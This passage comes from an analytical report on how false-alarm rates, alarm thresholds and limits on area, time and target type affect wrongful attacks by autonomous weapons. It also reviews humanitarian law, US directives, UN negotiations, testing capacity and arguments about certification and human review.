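The objection has more force for planning. Mercado and colleagues' planning aid was wrong when it lacked information that the operator had, such as the commander's intent. An operator who knew only that the aid was right in five missions out of eight could not tell in which three to reject its advice. They had to know what the aid had considered and notice what was missing. The 2018 review also recommends this, describing an operator who sees the constraints behind a plan, recognises that one no longer matters and tells the machine to ignore it.

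Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and options, not just offer them a choice to approve. They concede that such help is hard to evaluate, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. For example, a convoy commander who takes a sensible detour will look wrong if it leads into an ambush. To know whether an explanation helped, armies would have to record what the supervisor knew and considered at the time, as well as whether the vehicles arrived.

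## What changes when a weapon fires without a person checking each alarm?

When a weapon fires on its own alarms, each false alarm becomes an attack on something that is not a target. The expected number of these attacks is:

expected wrong attacks = non-targets examined × Pfa

If a group of weapons examines 10,000 harmless vehicles and buildings with a false-alarm probability (Pfa) of 0.001, it will attack about ten of them. The number would usually fall between 4 and 17 if the errors were independent. Adding a reviewer would not help if that person approved every alarm, but rejecting nine in ten false alarms would cut the expected number of wrong attacks from ten to one.

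The formula covers one verdict per object, but a circling drone may examine the same truck 100 times. If each look had an independent 0.001 chance of error, a harmless truck would have a 9.5% chance of being attacked, and about 950 out of 10,000 such trucks would be attacked. The real number would be lower because the software tends to repeat its verdict on the same truck.

### Limits on area, time and target type

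A commander can reduce wrong attacks without better software by limiting where the weapon searches, how long it searches and what it searches for. The table uses invented figures for an area with 10,000 non-targets and 20 real targets, eight of them tanks, at a Pd of 0.90. It assumes that few harmless objects look like tanks, so Pfa falls when the weapon may attack only tanks.

| Limit | Non-targets examined | Real targets examined | Pfa | Wrong attacks | Right attacks | Share of attacks that are right |
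|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20 | 0.001 | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| Random tenth of the area | 1,000 | 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Tenth of the area where intelligence places half the targets | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Tanks only, whole area | 10,000 | 8 | 0.0001 | 1 | 7.2 | 88% |
| Tanks only, in the area chosen by intelligence | 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 97% |

Limiting the weapon to a random tenth of the area prevents nine wrong attacks but also prevents nine in ten of the correct ones. The share of attacks that are correct rises only if the smaller area has a higher density of targets, or if the weapon is designed to find something that civilian objects seldom resemble.

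The longer a weapon operates, the more passing people and vehicles it can mistake for targets. On a road that carries 300 civilian vehicles an hour, a weapon with a false-alarm probability (Pfa) of 0.001 would attack an average of about 0.3 vehicles in a one-hour mission and three in a ten-hour mission. A shorter mission also leaves less time for conditions to change, such as villagers returning home or the sun heating the rocks.

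Capping the number of attacks each weapon can make helps less than it seems to. A drone with one warhead can make at most one wrong attack, but an army that launches 28 such drones into the unrestricted area should still expect ten wrong attacks.

### Why the alarm threshold must rise

An alarm threshold that works when a person checks each alarm is far too low for a weapon that fires by itself, because a false alarm may then kill a family in a car instead of wasting a reviewer's time.

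Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are real targets and the detector has a sensitivity (d′) of 3. The table shows the results of the best threshold under each of three views of how bad misses and false alarms are.

| Harm from a false alarm, compared with a miss | Pd | Pfa | Real targets flagged (of 100) | Non-targets flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth (a person checks each alarm) | 0.99 | 0.23 | 99 | 2,300 |
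| Equal | 0.49 | 0.0012 | 49 | 12 |
| Ten times as great | 0.21 | 0.00007 | 21 | 0.7 |

An army that removed the reviewers but kept the same threshold would make about 2,300 wrong attacks. Raising the threshold prevents nearly all of these, but the weapon then misses at least half of its targets. Commanders who want to hit more targets will be tempted to lower the threshold again. Engineers can't settle where to set it, because someone has to judge how wrongly killing a civilian compares with letting a tank escape.

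### What the law requires of each attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no exemption for machines. The most relevant duties here come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and, when in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. They must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption of civilian status to its law of war manual.

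The first duty requires more than detection. A soldier who has surrendered looks much like one who hasn't, and a farmer may carry a rifle. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross says it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. That risk extends to wounded, sick and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. A Pfa based on images of "armed" and "unarmed" people would not measure that risk.

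Objects can also change status. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Software could recognise the bus correctly and still cause an unlawful attack. This mistake is much less likely with tanks, warships and military radars, which are military by nature.

The treaty's presumption applies in cases of doubt, but the treaty gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. It is therefore unclear whether the presumption applies when the software gives a 90% probability that a truck is military. The 90% may also be wrong, since a model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy in unfamiliar conditions.

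The duty to verify depends on what else the attacker could have done. If a drone could send a picture to an analyst and wait 20 seconds, it is hard to argue that firing at once took every feasible precaution, however low the drone's false-alarm probability. The argument is easier when an incoming missile will hit in five seconds, or when the enemy has jammed the radio link. But if an army chooses to buy drones without a radio link, it is harder for it to argue that asking a person was impossible.

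### Can any error rate satisfy the law?

A commander can arguably use an error rate like any other fact about a weapon. Artillery crews know how widely their shells scatter, and commanders account for this when they weigh the expected harm to civilians. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a United Nations draft from December 2025, would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. If the error rate leads a commander to expect ten wrong attacks, the commander has in a sense anticipated them.

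The comparison with artillery is imperfect because shells scatter around a target that a person has chosen, while a false alarm selects a different target. The commander can predict the number of wrong attacks but not whom they will kill. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes this objection, noting that users of these weapons likely will not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

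The Red Cross would therefore restrict autonomous weapons by type of target instead of by error rate. It wants a ban on those that target people or are triggered by their presence, and it would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, says autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wants each state to decide how people control them.

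Neither side proposes a minimum PPV, and one would probably work better for rejecting weapons than for approving them. If a third of a weapon's attacks hit non-targets, its users can hardly claim to have verified their targets. But even a PPV of 99.9% would not justify an attack when other available information showed that the vehicle was an ambulance.

### US rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in 2023. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the directive's requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It requires realistic testing but sets no maximum probability of false alarm (Pfa). Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again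 before fielding. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions.

In a June 2026 memo, President Trump ordered an update of the directive to account for AI's growing capabilities. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memo lists assurance among its four aims, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But according to War on the Rocks, the memo names no office to do this work and provides no funding for it, and it requires the military to deploy new models within a month.

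The memo also ends contracts with companies that restrict how the military uses their technology. Anthropic had asked for a contract term barring the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it in any way it considered lawful. A supplier that knows its model fails too often for a particular use would therefore find it harder to rule out that use.

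The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further than the directive in anticipating such weapons. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to publish error rates.

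### The United Nations talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In early September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement.

The December 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons did not mention reliability. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that participants in a consultation the following month pointed out that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. By July the draft required weapons to identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, but the final report left reliability out again. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls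 for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which also lost its references to explainability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons.

The final report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Washington had sought flexibility on this point, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A state could argue that a commander exercises judgment by setting the area, time and target type before launch, even if nobody checks the alarms afterwards.

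The earlier drafts addressed false alarms more directly. The December 2025 text called for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, for tests that included realistic simulations, and for steps to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The group's chair says the report contains many measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and Human Rights Watch does not list testing or automation bias among the September deletions. But the report does not mention reliability, so a state could test a weapon, find a high Pfa and still deploy it if it considered the weapon lawful.

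The definition of an autonomous weapon also makes testing harder, because it covers weapons and other components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that in a network, a sensor may find the target, a program may confirm it and a separate machine may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. A false-alarm probability (Pfa) measured for one combination of components may not hold for the next.

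In November, the member states met to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries proposed negotiating a set of rules, but Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations (Stanciuc, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, 2026). The states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The month before the meeting, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, but under the consensus rule one objection is enough to stop a treaty.

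### Proving that false alarms are rare

It takes a lot of testing to establish that a weapon has a low false-alarm probability (Pfa). To be 95% confident that the Pfa is no higher than 0.001, testers must show the weapon about 3,000 independent non-targets without one false alarm, because a weapon with a Pfa of exactly 0.001 would pass this test only about 5% of the time. If it gives one false alarm, they need about 4,700 non-targets. For a Pfa of 0.0001, these numbers are ten times as large. Testers also have to repeat the tests for snow, desert and towns, and at least partly repeat them when the software changes.

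In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed roughly half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the US office best placed to check such figures. The office tests weapons under realistic conditions, independently of their developers. War on the Rocks reports that it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has also lost staff, and the department relies on test results from the companies that sell the software. The latest public comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024, and no independent programme exists to show whether the gap has closed.

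The cuts make it more likely that the only figures on false alarms come from people with a reason to want the weapon approved. They don't show that nobody measures false alarms, because War on the Rocks mainly discusses large general-purpose models and individual armed services still run their own tests.

The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals for weapons against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memo that tells officials to reuse earlier test data and finish legal reviews within about ten days. They need not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time if the new site resembles the old one, but if a system tested in a desert moves to a coast full of gulls, its old probability of false alarm (Pfa)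 may be badly wrong. The memo would require a new safety review only if officials counted the gulls as a material change that creates a new risk.

Critics go further and doubt that any test can predict errors in war. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that realistic simulations can indicate performance only for simpler weapons with fixed behaviour. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation says that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Distribution shift gives critics good reason to worry, but the same objection applies to soldiers, whose training can't reproduce combat either. A commander can also use a weapon only in conditions like those in its tests, which is more practical for attacking warships in open sea than trucks in a city.

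Removing human review makes the problem worse by removing a source of data. When people check alarms, each rejection adds to a count of false alarms, and the army can see from a rise in that count that conditions have changed. A weapon that fires by itself produces no such count, and the explosion may destroy the evidence. An army could first run the software silently on real missions, with people making every decision, and record where it would have fired. This would measure Pfa in the field without hurting anyone, though the measurement might no longer hold once the enemy changed its camouflage.

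### Certification instead of case-by-case control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that people should certify weapons in advance rather than control each shot. Cummings proposes two stages. A senior commander first decides whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, rigorous tests must show that the weapon can find that target and follow the rules of engagement, and that it does both significantly better than people would in similar circumstances.

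Cummings points to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which already meets this standard for well-mapped buildings and bridges. A bomber pilot on the same mission is too busy flying the aircraft and avoiding missiles to have much real control, so the meaningful decision comes earlier, when officials approve the target.

Cummings concluded in 2019 that machine vision was too unreliable for moving targets and that engineers did not know how to test it for such errors. Vision software has improved since then, but recent studies of distribution shift show that the testing problem remains. A certificate is reliable only if the tests behind it are, and the US offices that would run those tests have lost staff.

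Certification also can't catch a mistake in the first stage. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomb hit the coordinates officials had approved, but those were wrong because of faulty maps and a flawed review. The strike on the school at Minab in Iran seems to have been similar. Someone who looks at the target just before a strike might notice such an error, although Cummings would reply that a pilot under fire seldom does.

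### Do machines only have to beat people?

Cummings argues that if autonomous weapons ever proved better than people at identifying moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use them. Such weapons could still make many mistakes, because people make terrible ones too. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots mistook American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

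A machine with a lower false-alarm rate than a person can still make more wrongful attacks if it examines more vehicles. A person who examines 100 harmless vehicles with a false-alarm rate of 2% wrongly attacks two, while a machine that examines 10,000 with a rate of 0.1% attacks ten. Software errors can also happen all at once. Suppose people make ten separate mistakes a year, while a fleet of drones has a 1% yearly chance of a software fault that causes 1,000. Both average ten mistakes a year. After one person's mistake, others can take more care, but 500 drones running the same faulty program may all fire before anyone notices.

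A weapon that fires on its own should also be compared with people who use the software, not with people working alone. If a reviewer rejects even some of the machine's false alarms without rejecting many real ones, the two together will do better than the machine alone. The case for leaving people out is strongest when they can't act in time. Cummings notes that even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and respond, which is why defences against rockets can already fire automatically.

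### Is rushed review better than none?

Cummings argues that people who must make life-and-death decisions with too much information and too little time are very far from having meaningful control. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. The record of hurried approvals supports them. The problem gets worse when designers count on a reviewer, because they will set the alarm threshold to let more false alarms through.

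In the threshold table, the setting for human review produces about 2,300 false alarms. If hurried reviewers reject 90% of them, about 230 wrong attacks remain. With the higher threshold and no reviewer, 12 wrong attacks occur. The reviewers would have to reject 99.5% of the false alarms to match that.

This is a reason to give reviewers fewer alarms rather than to remove the reviewers. Checking all 2,400 alarms at the lower threshold for one minute each would take 40 hours. The higher threshold produces only 61 alarms, so in the same time reviewers could spend nearly 40 minutes on each and look for new evidence. If they rejected three-quarters of the false alarms, the number of wrong attacks would fall from 12 to three. The army would still miss half of the real targets, and it would have to accept that or find a better detector.
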